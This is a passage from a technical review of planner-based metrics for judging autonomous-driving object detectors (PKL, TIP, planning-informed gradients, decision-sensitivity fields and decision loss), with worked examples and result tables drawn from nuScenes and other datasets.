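The first assumption makes PKL an open-loop metric. If a phantom lasts for half a second, a real planner can resume its course once it disappears, but PKL compares plans that extend almost four seconds ahead without any correction. A driver behind the ego vehicle also can't respond to its braking in this comparison. Philion and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that, over a short horizon, the metric should show how well perception supports anticipation.

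They regard the third assumption as a convenience of their implementation, but it affects the size of the scores. Suppose that in the case of the phantom ahead, the ego vehicle chooses one of the three actions and sticks to it, and the actions lead to different squares at all fifteen moments. The divergence between the two distributions of complete paths is still 1.83 nats, but PKL adds 1.83 for every moment, for a total of 27.4. An error that separates the paths early therefore scores higher than one that separates them late, even if the planner's choice between the paths shifts by the same amount.

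### Tests with artificial errors

The planner had to predict driving well enough for changes in its plan to be meaningful. On recorded drives outside its training set, its most probable square was correct 19% of the time and was on average 1.27 m from the true position. Philion and colleagues tested whether PKL, computed with this imperfect planner, responded sensibly when they altered the labelled objects in known ways.

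They first added random noise to the positions, headings and sizes of the boxes, deleted boxes at random, and inserted false boxes at random places. PKL and NDS both worsened as each kind of error increased. PKL was more sensitive than NDS to heading errors, which makes sense because the planner has to anticipate where other cars will go.

A second test removed five vehicles from every scene and varied which five. NDS stayed roughly the same whether the missing vehicles were near or far, slow or fast. PKL rose when the missing vehicles were closer to the ego vehicle or moving faster. This behaviour came from the training data, whereas designers of distance and motion weights build it in by hand.

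They then removed objects one at a time to see how much each mattered. The objects that mattered most were plausible choices, but not always the closest. To test phantom detections, they placed a 1 m by 1 m box at each point of a grid around the ego vehicle and coloured the grid by the resulting PKL. The highest values lay mostly along the vehicle's most likely path.

Real detections from MEGVII, a leading detector at the time, gave similar results. The detector's worst moment on the nuScenes validation set was a false detection just in front of the ego vehicle, which made the truck ahead appear to be reversing, and the planner predicted a stop. Its best moment came during a wait at a traffic light, where it falsely detected several pedestrians nearby, but these had no effect because the car was standing still anyway. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that a robotaxi looking for its passenger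 would need to detect pedestrians correctly in that situation, and they propose PKL as an addition to the ordinary scores.

Removing and restoring single objects can also rank road users that the car cannot see well. In *What's Hidden Matters*, Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026) retrained the planner and calculated how much PKL would fall if each hidden road user became visible. One of their examples is a truck about to pull out of a construction site behind a parked flatbed. The occlusion filter in P-AP would discard such objects. The researchers used the ranking to choose training scenes for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One model's accuracy was 0.543 with these scenes, compared with 0.405 when the hidden road users were chosen at random. The test scenes also came from the top of the PKL ranking, which favoured the models trained on scenes chosen by that ranking.

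### Asking people which errors are dangerous

None of these tests had an independent standard of danger, so Philion and colleagues recruited human raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each rater saw two animations of the same two-second scene with different detection errors and chose the more dangerous set of errors. Over 75 scenes and 730 responses, raters agreed with PKL 79% of the time and with NDS 21%.

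PKL and NDS disagreed on these scenes. Choosing such scenes is an efficient way to separate the two metrics, but it means the 79% does not measure how often PKL agrees with people in general. Each scene also had only about ten responses, and responses to the same scene are not independent evidence.

The errors used in the study gave PKL an advantage. The noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m in position and size and 4 degrees in heading. Each object had a 5% chance of going missing, and every frame contained exactly one phantom. The two versions of a scene therefore differed mainly in where the phantom and the missing objects were, and location barely affects NDS. A simple distance weight might also have beaten NDS, but the study did not include one. NDS is also meant for a whole dataset, so the team had to adapt it to score two-second clips.

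The raters had no training in driving research, and their comments show that some misunderstood the task. Several correctly noted that the detector had missed a car to the side or behind, but others wrote that the self-driving car had hit something, apparently mistaking a false detection for a real obstacle. The result supports the claim that the location of an error matters to people, but it cannot show that PKL identifies the errors that cause crashes.

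### Ranking the nuScenes submissions

Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), including two of PKL's inventors, applied PKL to the submissions to the nuScenes detection challenge in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*. PKL was somewhat correlated with mAP, so a detector that did well on one metric tended to do well on the other, but not always. The correlation doesn't show which metric is better for choosing a detector when the two disagree. Testing that would require driving with the detectors.

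Ceccarelli and Montecchi found that average precision and PKL ranked the two detectors in their filtering experiment in opposite order. REG had the higher average precision, 0.45 against 0.32 for FCOS3D, but its mean PKL before filtering was far worse, at 79.0 against 4.1. They attribute this to PKL's sensitivity to size, heading and velocity. However, REG's PKL is suspiciously high, above the 54.6 that Philion and colleagues obtained for a detector that reports nothing. The two figures come from different scenes, so they are not strictly comparable, but either REG's errors were worse for the plan than seeing no objects or something in the set-up did not suit the planner.

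PKL also requires the evaluator to choose a confidence threshold for each detector. Guo and colleagues used the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1 score. A different threshold can change the ranking, because PKL counts every low-confidence false detection that reaches the planner.

Comparisons between scenes are limited for two further reasons. PKL worsens rapidly as the number of cars grows, so a detector tested in dense traffic will look worse than one tested on quiet streets. The planner is also not given the route, so at a junction it must divide its probability among the possible exits. A detection error may change that division even though the ego vehicle's actual route is already settled.

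### Comparison with the Object Criticality Model

If PKL and the hand-made weights both measure danger, they should agree on which frames contain dangerous errors. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compared PKL with the Object Criticality Model. It combined the model's weighted precision and recall into a critical F1 score, then applied that score and PKL to cars detected by SSN, a LiDAR detector, in about 900 nuScenes frames.

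They repeated the comparison on frames with up to three phantoms added near the ego vehicle, and on frames with up to three nearby detections deleted. The table gives the rank correlations, signed so that 1 means full agreement.

| Frames | Any number of cars | At most 8 cars | At most 4 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered detections | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Deleted detections | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
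| Added phantoms | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The agreement is weak in ordinary frames and moderate only for deleted detections in light traffic. In a separate test on 100 frames, the team added between one and five errors of each kind. PKL was more sensitive to phantoms, and the critical F1 score was more sensitive to misses. An engineer can also tell the two kinds of error apart from the model's separate weighted precision and recall, while PKL combines both kinds into one number.

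The disagreement appears in a frame where the ego vehicle is turning right at a junction while two cars cross in front of it. Rønnestad and colleagues scored SSN and a version of PointPillars on this frame, then added a phantom 5 m ahead and 3 m to the side, and separately deleted the car closest to the ego vehicle.

| | PointPillars, PKL | SSN, PKL | PointPillars, critical F1 | SSN, critical F1 |
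|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detections | 0.68 | 3.67 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Phantom added | 20.74 | 5.17 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Closest car deleted | 4.50 | 3.31 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

PointPillars reported two phantoms almost directly in front of the ego vehicle. The Object Criticality Model rates them as serious errors because they are close, but they hardly changed the plan. PKL may be right here, since the ego vehicle was turning and the phantoms may have been outside its path. Adding a third phantom raised PKL thirtyfold, so the effect of an error depends on which other errors are present.

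SSN's PKL score improved when the team deleted the correct detection of the closest car. Two errors can push the plan in opposite directions and partly cancel out, and PKL measures only their net effect. The score reasonably describes what happened to this plan, but it is a poor reason to prefer a detector that misses nearby cars. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using the two metrics together.

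### The planner, its data and its horizon

A PKL score depends heavily on the planner used to compute it, as well as on the detector. Philion and colleagues present their planning network as one possible choice and publish the code for training others, which takes about a day on a single graphics card. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) used PKL to select frames for a more compute-intensive detector setting. This selection captured 87% of the achievable gain for PKL's own planner but 24% for a simple braking controller, compared with 12% for random selection.

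A second limit comes from the training data. The planner imitates the drivers in the nuScenes recordings, so its probabilities are least reliable in situations those drivers rarely met. It also learned only from labelled objects, so its training included no phantom objects, flickering boxes or cars that vanish for a few frames. But the score depends on how it reacts to these errors. The planner in a real car receives imperfect detections all the time, and its engineers can tune it to tolerate them. PKL may therefore exaggerate the effect of errors that such a planner would ignore.

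Philion and colleagues improved the planner by training it on the paths of all labelled cars, about 1.2 million paths. The average position error on test drives was 1.27 m with this training set, compared with 1.47 m when the planner was trained on the ego vehicle's own paths alone. The larger set adds more examples of driving, but they come from the same streets in Boston and Singapore.

The horizon and the size of the grid determine which errors can count. At 40 km/h the ego vehicle covers about 42 m in 3.75 seconds, which fits within the 60 m of grid ahead. At 108 km/h it reaches the edge in two seconds. Braking from that speed at 5 m/s² takes 90 m, so the ego vehicle could not stop at that rate before reaching a stopped car that had just entered the grid. To use PKL for motorway driving, an evaluator would have to train a planner with a larger grid, and with a longer horizon to cover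 slower responses to distant traffic.

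## Asking the planner which errors matter

PKL compares two finished plans, so it can show that an error changed the ego vehicle's plan but not whether the new plan was worse. Many planners contain the information needed to judge that, because they score each possible action by adding up penalties for coming close to other road users, leaving the lane, braking sharply and so on, then choose the action with the lowest total. Evaluators can measure how a perception error changes these totals or, if they can't read them, run the planner on altered scenes and check whether its action changes.

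### Weighting errors by the slope of the cost

In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) weight the error on each object by how steeply the planning cost changes as that object moves. They object to PKL's reliance on one neural planner, and note that most real vehicles used planners based on search or optimisation. They base their metric on the cost function alone, because different planners can minimise the same function.

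Their cost function is a weighted sum of features such as distance from the lane centre, control effort and closeness to other road users. They estimate the weights from recorded driving by looking for values that make the recorded paths close to optimal. The planning-informed (PI) version of any ordinary error metric is then

PI-Metric = (1/N) × Σ f(a, g) × Metric(a), summed over the N road users a

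Here g holds the gradients: g(a) is the size of the change in cost per unit of movement of road user a. The function f turns the gradients into a weight, for example

f(a, g) = 1 + g(a) / Σ g

With this choice, every weight lies between 1 and 2, so an error on the most influential road user counts at most twice as much as the same error on one with no influence. This is a mild correction compared with the 1/d³ weights of Deng and colleagues.

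Ivanovic and Pavone first tried the idea in a simulated head-on encounter, comparing two forecasts of the other vehicle's path with identical displacement errors. One forecast veered into the ego vehicle's path and the other steered away from it. The gradient was 0.90 for the first, 0.21 for the second, and 0.57 for the true path. In this test they raised the weight only when a forecast's gradient exceeded that of the true path, so the dangerous forecast had a weight of 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 and the other had a weight of 1. The dangerous forecast therefore scores a third worse by their formula, although they report a difference of 25%.

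They then learned a cost function from 128 nuScenes scenes. Minimising it reproduced the human drivers' paths fairly well, with the largest error in a scene averaging 0.6 to 0.7 m along each axis. To score a detector, they divided the nuScenes matching limit by 1 + g, where g is the gradient. If g is 1, a detection that normally has to lie within 2 m of the real object must lie within 1 m.

The Megvii detector's average precision on cars fell under this rule. Tighter limits cannot raise a score, so the fall shows little more than that some of Megvii's position errors concerned objects that influence the plan. The rule also does not weight the most serious errors, because a complete miss or a phantom far from any real object counts the same at any matching limit. Ivanovic and Pavone scored only this detector and did not drive with it, so their claim that the metric better estimates closed-loop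 performance remains untested for detection.

A gradient also describes the cost only very close to one point. Li and Yang illustrate this limitation using a cost of 1/d, where d is the distance to an object in metres.

| True distance | Reported distance | Gradient × error | Actual change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.9 m | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 2 m | 2.5 m | 0.125 | 0.100 |

The gradient ranks the second error as worse, although the first changes the cost more. Ivanovic and Pavone's penalty for closeness can go wrong in a similar way. It is a bell curve, which is flat at its peak and far out on its sides, so it gives a gradient of zero to an object reported exactly on top of the ego vehicle. In the nuScenes version, the penalty also depends only on the closest road user, now or in the forecast, so everyone else has no gradient at that moment, including a second pedestrian one step behind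 the first.

### Which errors change the comparison of actions

Li and Yang compare the full costs of actions, so they do not need gradients. They call their metric Transcendental Idealism of Planner (TIP), after Kant's doctrine that we know objects only as our faculties present them. They use four cases with traffic cones to explain why they do not simply measure how far the planned path moves.

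- A wrongly perceived cone makes the car take a wide detour. The path changes a lot, and the car loses a little time.
- An error makes the car swerve slightly to the right, and it hits a cone. The path hardly changes, but there is a collision.
- The car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, and an error makes it switch sides. The path changes a lot at no cost.
- Two phantom cones appear, one on each side of the car. It drives straight on as before, but the planner now rates that path as much more dangerous.

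TIP treats planning as the maximisation of expected utility, where utility is the reverse of cost. The perception model supplies a probability distribution over possible scenes, and the planner chooses the action with the highest average utility under that distribution. Let a* be the best action in the true scene and a any alternative. The preference score is

ξ = expected utility of a* − expected utility of a

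If perception keeps ξ positive for every alternative, the planner still chooses a*.

Li and Yang work this through for a car 2 m wide in the middle of a road 6 m wide, with one cone somewhere on a line across the road. The car can drive on or brake hard. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is within 1 m of the centre and 0 otherwise, while braking always has a utility of −5. The cone is actually between 2 and 3 m left of the centre, with every position in that range equally likely, but the detector places it between 0 and 1 m left.

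| | Drive on | Brake hard | Preference for driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scene | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Perceived scene | −10 | −5 | −5 |

The error turns a preference of 5 for driving on into a preference of 5 for braking. To find how much of the error causes this change, Li and Yang treat the error and the utilities as functions of the cone's position and project one onto the other, as with vectors.

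1. Subtract the true distribution from the perceived one. The result is +1 between 0 and 1 m to the left, −1 between 2 and 3 m to the left, and 0 elsewhere. The energy of the error, meaning the integral of its square, is 1 + 1 = 2.
2. Subtract the utility of braking from the utility of driving on. The result is −5 within 1 m of the centre and +5 on the rest of the road. Its energy is 25 × 6 = 150.
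3. Multiply the two functions and integrate: (+1)(−5) + (−1)(+5) = −10. This equals the change in preference, from +5 to −5.
4. The part of the error that lies along the utility difference has an energy of (−10)²/150 = 0.67, which is one third of 2.

That third is the planning-critical error. The other two thirds are planning-invariant, because they don't change the comparison between driving on and braking. An error can also be entirely planning-invariant. If the detector had placed the cone between 2 and 3 m to the right, it would have been wrong by about 5 m, but the preference for driving on would still have been 5.

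The one-third share does not measure severity. On a road 8 m wide, the utility difference would have an energy of 200 and the share would fall to a quarter, even though the same error would still make the car brake unnecessarily. The TIP score therefore uses the change in preference. The evaluator collects the candidate paths that the planner considers when given the true objects and when given the detected objects, calculates the change in ξ for each alternative, and keeps the most negative result. In the cone example, the score is −10. An error scores zero if it only strengthens the preference for the right action, as it would if the cone might be in the car's path, braking was already the better choice, and the detector wrongly reported that the cone was certainly there.

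### How Li and Yang tested the score

Li and Yang used the planner built by their company, QCraft. In weekly road tests of 10,000 miles, a human had to intervene about once every 111 miles. The planner's utility function covers smooth motion, distance to obstacles, traffic rules and progress.

One test removed a stationary obstacle from the detections of a car travelling at 14 m/s. With a version of the planner tuned for comfort, which brakes at up to 4 m/s², the car needs about 30 m to stop. Scores from PKL and Deng and colleagues' SDE-APD were worse the closer the missed obstacle was. TIP's worst score was for the miss at 30 m, because the car could only just have stopped at that distance and would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 m even after detecting it. Whether that order is right depends on how the utility function treats collisions. Braking at 4 m/s² over 20 m would still have cut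 the speed at impact from 14 to about 6 m/s, making the collision much less severe for anyone the car hit.

The metrics differed less on real detections. Over 15 rounds of training, one detector's NDS tended to keep rising, while neither TIP nor PKL improved much after the seventh round. This suggests that the later training did little for driving, though nobody tested this by driving with the saved versions. TIP, PKL and NDS also ranked three finished detectors in the same order, so that comparison gives no reason to choose one metric over another.

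The team then picked 258 pairs of scenes where TIP and another metric disagreed about which scene contained the worse error, and asked ten drivers to judge. The drivers sided with TIP in 82% of its disagreements with NDS, 66% of those with SDE-APD and 61% of those with PKL. TIP's lead over PKL is modest, and the figures cover only cases of disagreement.

The fourth cone case accounts for much of the difference between TIP and PKL. In one scene with artificial phantoms, a false vehicle on each side left the ego vehicle's path almost unchanged. PKL was 0.25, close to its best value of zero, but TIP was −61.7. Li and Yang count this as a serious error that PKL misses. This is partly reasonable, because the same phantoms slightly closer to the car might have stopped it. But the car drove correctly, so TIP penalizes the detector for a danger that existed only in the planner's calculation. A more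 convincing example is a phantom ahead of a slow car, which barely changed the car's path but made it brake with a jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of 76 m/s³, compared with 0.7 m/s³ without the phantom.

TIP requires a planner that can assign a utility to any action in any scene. A neural network that outputs a single path doesn't provide these utilities. Li and Yang adapted TIP to the neural planner behind PKL by using the probability of each path as its utility, but a probable path is not necessarily a good one. Like PKL, TIP depends on its planner. In Cong and Luong's frame-selection test, TIP was no better than PKL at finding the frames that mattered to a simple braking controller.

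### Testing the planner with hypothetical objects

Changing the scene and watching how the planner responds requires no access to the planner's costs. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects one at a time from a simulated scene and uses the resulting change in driving as the standard for each object's relevance. It then judges a learned planner's attention weights against that standard. Researchers often read these internal numbers as a sign of what a network relies on.

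Removing an object can understate its relevance if another object has the same effect on the plan. Suppose two cars are each close enough to make the ego vehicle stop. Removing either one doesn't change the plan, so neither appears relevant. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by inserting one object into an empty scene and measuring how the planned path changes.

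Insertion can also show where a missed object would matter before anyone knows what the detector has missed. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it while the car is driving to decide which parts of a camera image to examine more closely. The paper compares this to a driver checking the blind spot before changing lanes, because a car there would change the decision, however unlikely one is to be there.

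They define the decision-sensitivity field as the set of object states x whose insertion into the scene S would change the planner's action π:

Field(S) = {x : π(S with an object at x) ≠ π(S)}

Their main planner is a braking controller with three actions: keep speed, decelerate and brake hard. For each object in a 2.4 m wide corridor ahead of the car, it calculates the braking needed to stop 2 m short of the object after a reaction time of 0.4 seconds. The car decelerates if the largest of these values is at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s².

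These rules determine the field. At 10 m/s the car covers 4 m during the reaction time, so an object r metres ahead requires braking at 100/(2(r − 6)) m/s². If the car is keeping its speed, an unseen object up to 56 m ahead would change its action. If it is already decelerating, only an object within about 20 m would make it brake hard. If it is already braking hard, the field is empty, because no stronger action exists.

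The action can still be wrong when the field is empty, because the car may be braking for an object that isn't there. The method therefore also checks the support, the detections that justify the current action. For the braking controller, the support is every detected object whose own demand reaches the threshold for that action.

1. Run a detector on a small copy of the image, 320 pixels on its longer side, and let the planner choose a provisional action.
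2. Find the field and the support, and mark the parts of the image that they cover.
3. Run the detector on those parts at higher resolution, and replace the earlier detections there.
4. Let the planner choose again. Repeat from step 2 if the new field or support covers parts of the image that the detector has not yet checked, up to a limit of three rounds.

Suppose the first pass reports a phantom 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. Stopping for it requires 100/18, or 5.6 m/s², so the car brakes hard and the field is empty. The closer look at the support removes the phantom, and the action returns to keeping speed. The field now extends up to 56 m, and the second round finds a pedestrian 37 m ahead that the first pass missed. Stopping for the pedestrian requires 1.6 m/s², so the car decelerates. With only one round, the check would have ended before finding the pedestrian.

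### When the method gives the same action as a full image

Pham Cong and colleagues compare the result with the action the planner would choose if the detector had processed the whole image at 960 pixels. They prove that the loop returns exactly this reference action if four conditions hold.

- Insertion stability: objects that would not change the action individually do not change it together. A planner that adds up the demands of all objects violates this, because two objects that each reach 60% of a threshold exceed it jointly.
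- A certifying support: the action survives the removal of any detections outside the support, even if one unseen object outside the field appears at the same time.
- Locality: the detector finds the same objects in a cropped part of the image as it would find there in the whole image.
- Coverage: every object that the reference detector would report inside the field has the centre of its image box in a part that the loop has checked.

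The proof changes the loop's final scene into the reference scene in two steps. It first removes the detections that the loop never checked, and the second condition ensures that this does not change the action. It then adds the reference objects missing from the scene. Coverage ensures that these objects all lie outside the field, so none of them changes the action alone, and insertion stability ensures that they do not change it together.

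The first two conditions hold exactly for the braking controller and for a planner that picks from a fixed set of paths and scores each by its worst conflict with any object. The other two concern the detector and hold only approximately on real images. Cropping removes context and cuts through objects, and the team tests the field on a coarse grid with one size of object. The table shows how often each method led to the reference action on three datasets.

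| Agreement with the reference action (%) | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Argoverse-HD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only, 320 pixels | 92.7 | 85.3 | 78.8 |
| First pass with learned distance and speed estimates | 96.5 | 94.7 | 91.4 |
| Whole image at 512 pixels | 97.7 | 96.4 | 94.5 |
| Field and support | 98.7 | 98.2 | 97.5 |

The full method used 22% to 27% of the pixels that the reference needed, slightly fewer than the whole image at 512 pixels. Even the first pass often agrees with the reference because most frames require no braking. The second row shows that better distance and speed estimates, which the last three rows and the reference share, account for most of the improvement over the first pass. The field's contribution is clearest in frames where the first pass missed the object that should have decided the action. In those frames, the full method agreed with the reference 88%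 to 94% of the time, compared with 75% to 81% for the whole image at 512 pixels.

The reference is only a better detector, so agreeing with it does not guarantee correct driving. On nuScenes, the car should have braked on 147 occasions according to the human labels. The reference missed 45 of them and braked unnecessarily 65 times, while the full method missed 48 and braked unnecessarily 41 times. On Argoverse-HD, the reference missed 34 of 71 occasions and the full method missed 36. The method therefore mainly saves computation and avoids some false alarms, but it misses slightly more occasions when the car should brake. In a simulated test on 155 routes, it braked hard unnecessarily 3.1 times per drive, compared with 4.0 for the reference.

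Each field is specific to one planner. When Pham Cong and colleagues switched to a controller that follows a curved path but kept the straight-path controller's field and support, agreement on Argoverse 2 was 94.6%, compared with 97.5% when they used the new controller's own field and support. The method also saves fewer pixels when a planner is sensitive to a wider area. With the planner that picks from fixed paths, it needed two thirds of the reference's pixels.

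An evaluation could use the field to sort a detector's misses by whether they would change the action, but it would also inherit the planner's mistakes. The braking controller brakes only for objects inside its corridor. A child standing 2 m to the side and about to step into the road is outside the field at every speed, so missing the child would count as harmless. Gradient weights and TIP scores have the same weakness, because an object the cost function leaves out cannot add to either.

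## Judging the decision by its cost in the true scene

PKL and TIP judge a perception error by a planner's own probabilities or utilities, so a planner with poor judgement produces a poor score. An evaluator can instead let the planner choose an action, then use a separate loss function to work out what that action costs among the objects that are really there. This cost is the decision loss. Cong and Luong use it to compare two outputs for the same camera image, one from a cheap run of a detector and one from an expensive run. The decision value of the expensive run is

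V = L(action chosen from the cheap output, true scene) − L(action chosen from the expensive output, true scene)

The true scene means the labelled objects. V is positive if the run that uses more compute leads to a better action and negative if it leads to a worse one. V is usually zero if both runs lead to the same action, even if their lists of objects differ greatly.

In the main experiments, both runs use the detector YOLOv8s. The low-compute run shrinks the image to 320 pixels on its longer side, and the high-compute run shrinks it to 640. Below, an upgrade means replacing the low-compute output with the high-compute one.

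### The loss of a braking command

The main planner is the three-action braking controller that Pham Cong and colleagues later used to test hypothetical objects. The loss of its command takes five steps to calculate.

1. Place each detected object on the road by estimating its position from the image.
2. Find the hardest braking that any object in the controller's corridor requires, up to a cap of 9 m/s².
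3. Let the controller choose its command a, which is 0 for keeping speed, 2.5 m/s² for decelerating and 6 m/s² for braking hard.
4. Repeat step 2 with the labelled objects to get the deceleration a* that the true scene requires.
5. Compare the command with the requirement:

L = max(0, a* − a)² + 0.12 × max(0, a − a*)² + 0.02 × |a − previous command| + (6 if a* − a ≥ 8)

The first term penalises braking too gently, and the second penalises braking too hard. A command that is 2 m/s² too gentle gets a penalty of 4, while one that is 2 m/s² too hard gets 0.48. The third term discourages changing the command. The last term applies only when the car keeps its speed even though it would have to brake at 8 m/s² or more to stop in time, because either braking command would leave a smaller shortfall.

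### Two missed buses

Cong and Luong illustrate the measure with two nuScenes frames. In each, the cheap run misses a bus and the expensive run finds it.

In one frame the bus is outside the car's corridor, but the position estimated from the image puts it inside, and the controller brakes hard. The published value of −4.44 follows from the formula if the true scene requires no braking and the car had been keeping its speed. The cheap output then has a loss of zero and the expensive output has a loss of 0.12 × 6² + 0.02 × 6 = 4.44, so V = 0 − 4.44 = −4.44.

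In the other frame the bus is in the corridor, and detecting it makes the car slow down, as it should. Suppose the true scene requires braking at 2 m/s² and the car was again keeping its speed. Driving on would have a cost of 2² = 4. Slowing at 2.5 m/s² has a cost of 0.12 × 0.5² + 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.08, so V = 4 − 0.08 = 3.92.

Recall counts one recovered bus in both cases. The loss can be far larger when the car fails to brake in an emergency. If the true scene requires braking at 9 m/s² and the car keeps its speed, the loss is 81 + 6 = 87, about 20 times that of the unnecessary hard stop. A few such frames can therefore largely determine the total loss for a dataset.

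### How often an upgrade made the decision worse

Cong and Luong measured decision value on nuScenes and three other sources of recorded driving: KITTI, nuPlan and NAVSIM. Besides the braking controller, they tested

- a trajectory controller that compares 35 combinations of braking and sideways movement over three seconds;
- the neural planner behind PKL, with a loss equal to the average distance between its most probable path and the path the recorded car took;
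- two published planners, PDM-Closed and IDM, with a nuPlan loss that penalises collisions and passing within 1 m of an object;
- an end-to-end camera planner, whose cheap run halves the width and height of each image.

They also calculated what could be achieved by an oracle, an imaginary selector that knows V for every frame in advance. It upgrades the most valuable frames, up to a fifth of the total, and skips any upgrade that would do harm. The table gives results with positions estimated from the image. The last two columns show how much of the total loss in the run without upgrades each policy removed.

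| Data and planner | Frames whose loss changed | Made worse | Upgrade every frame | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, braking | 2,075 | 34.2% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
| KITTI, trajectory | 678 | 48.4% | 12.8% | 17.8% |
| KITTI, trajectory, 512 to 640 pixels | 266 | 53.8% | −0.6% | 5.2% |
| nuScenes, 85 scenes, braking | 273 | 39.6% | 16.5% | 27.8% |
| nuScenes, 85 scenes, PKL's planner | 1,612 | 49.3% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
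| nuScenes, 850 scenes, braking | 2,893 | 46.9% | 1.1% | 31.4% |
| nuPlan, PDM-Closed | 45 | 44.4% | 9.8% | 14.7% |
| NAVSIM, PDM-Closed | 1,004 | 62.1% | 1.3% | – |
| NAVSIM, end-to-end planner | 7,596 | 42.1% | −0.4% | – |

Most upgrades did not change the loss. Of those that did, between 34% and 62% made it worse. On the 850 nuScenes scenes, the upgrade helped the braking controller in 1,535 of 34,149 frames and harmed it in 1,358. On nuPlan, IDM's loss changed in only 5 of 1,440 cases, compared with 45 for PDM-Closed with the same detections.

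Upgrading every frame of the 850 scenes removed an estimated 1.1% of the loss, but the 95% interval runs from −18.3% to 17.4%, so the gain is not reliable. A few night scenes determine whether the estimate is positive or negative. Excluding the scene where upgrading did the most harm raises it to 9.1%, while excluding the scene where it did the most good instead lowers it to −2.2%. The oracle removed 31.4% of the loss, with a narrower interval of 25.7% to 37.2%, by upgrading fewer than one frame in twenty.

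As a baseline for these figures, switching between two equally good detectors that make different mistakes would harm about half of the affected decisions, and an oracle could still gain by choosing the frames where the switch happened to help. Cong and Luong checked this by replacing the detector itself. In two swaps between detectors of nearly equal recall, 45.5% and 52.4% of the affected braking decisions got worse. In three swaps from YOLOv8s to clearly better detectors, the share was only slightly lower, at 40.7% to 44.2%. But the better detectors removed 31% to 37% of the total loss, while the near-equal swaps changed it by 4.9% and −9.3%. The better detectors improved braking overall mainly because their helpful changes were larger than their harmful ones.

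Higher resolution alone improves braking decisions only up to a point. Pham Cong and colleagues compared the same controller's braking with human labels on three datasets and scored each braking episode as right or wrong. The average F1 score rose from 52.7% at 320 pixels to 61.4% at 640. It was 60.6% at 960 pixels and 61.6% at the cameras' full resolution, which requires processing about eight times as many pixels as 640.

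### Recovered misses and new false positives

The bus outside the corridor was a real object detected in the wrong place. To separate such position errors from missing and false objects, Cong and Luong gave every detection that matched a labelled object its true position and reran the braking controller. On the 85 nuScenes scenes, the share of affected decisions that got worse fell only from 39.6% to 35.5%.

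With positions corrected, false positives caused most of the remaining harm. In 76% of the harmed frames, the higher-resolution run added a false positive that the controller reacted to, and in 6% it recovered an object relevant to the controller's decision. In the frames that improved, those figures were 29% and 62%. Higher resolution reveals more real objects but also produces more false positives. A false positive in the corridor can make the controller stop the car, whereas recovering a car beside the road doesn't help it brake correctly.

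The same trade-off occurred on nuPlan. Per scene, the higher-compute run found 7.7 of about 18.5 objects in the camera's view, compared with 5.4 for the lower-compute run, but doubled the false positives from 0.83 to 1.68. When the team deleted the false positives from both outputs, PDM-Closed's safety loss changed in 6 cases instead of 45.

Position errors matter much more for the trajectory controller than for the braking controller. On KITTI, correcting the positions cut the trajectory controller's share of harmful upgrades from 48.4% to 3.0%, and the braking controller's from 34.2% to 24.6%. The correction cannot help with phantoms, detections that match no labelled object, because they have no true position. At least one phantom appears in 71% of nuScenes frames.

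### Thresholds and the definition of a good action

Both runs used a confidence threshold of 0.25, and more boxes passed it in the higher-resolution run. That run's extra phantoms might therefore come from a threshold that is too low for its resolution. Cong and Luong raised its threshold until both runs reported the same number of boxes. This cut its output from 4.18 to 2.59 boxes per frame and raised its precision from 0.58 to 0.76, above the lower-resolution run's 0.65. The share of harmful upgrades for the braking controller fell from 39.6% to 36.2%. Better thresholds reduce the harm but do not remove it, since the lowest share for any planner on nuScenes was still 24.4% across the 25 pairs of thresholds they tried.

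Requiring each detection to appear in three consecutive frames, as some trackers do, changed the shares on KITTI by at most 6.8 percentage points. Across 14 settings of the weights in the braking loss, upgrades did harm between 45% and 49% of the time on the 850 scenes.

The rule for a* is harder to defend because it treats every object in the corridor as something to stop behind, even a car driving ahead at the same speed. On the 850 scenes, 842 frames had a required deceleration of at least 3.5 m/s² while the ego car was moving at 3 m/s or more. In over three quarters of these frames, the object responsible was moving. In 87% of the frames where the recording was long enough to check, the driver braked barely or not at all over the next two seconds. Much of the largest loss therefore comes from frames where the car did not need to brake hard.

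Cong and Luong repeated the analysis with a rule that assumes the vehicle ahead keeps moving but may brake at 4 m/s². The share of harmful upgrades hardly changed, at 47.0%, so upgrades still often did harm. But upgrading every frame now removed 7.0% of the loss, with an interval of 2.8% to 11.1%, so the earlier finding that upgrading everything brings no reliable gain did not hold under the new rule. Any decision loss requires someone to define good driving, and here that definition affects the conclusion more than the confidence threshold does.

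### PKL and TIP as guides to upgrades

A planner-based metric should pick out the frames where better perception improves the driving. Cong and Luong tested this by scoring both outputs with PKL and TIP. For each metric, they upgraded the fifth of the frames where the score improved most and calculated the share of the oracle's gain this captured. They did the same with two simpler scores, the reduction in missed objects and the reduction in a risk-weighted detection error. All four scores require the labels and both outputs, so the test measures what they could achieve with perfect information.

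The table gives the results on the 85 nuScenes scenes, with corrected positions. The last two columns use PKL's planner. One measures how far the planner's path is from the recorded drive, and the other measures how far it is from the path the planner chooses when given the labelled objects.

| Score used to choose upgrades | Braking controller | PKL's planner, recorded drive | PKL's planner, its own plan |
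|---|---|---|---|
| PKL | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| TIP | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Missed objects | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Risk-weighted error | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
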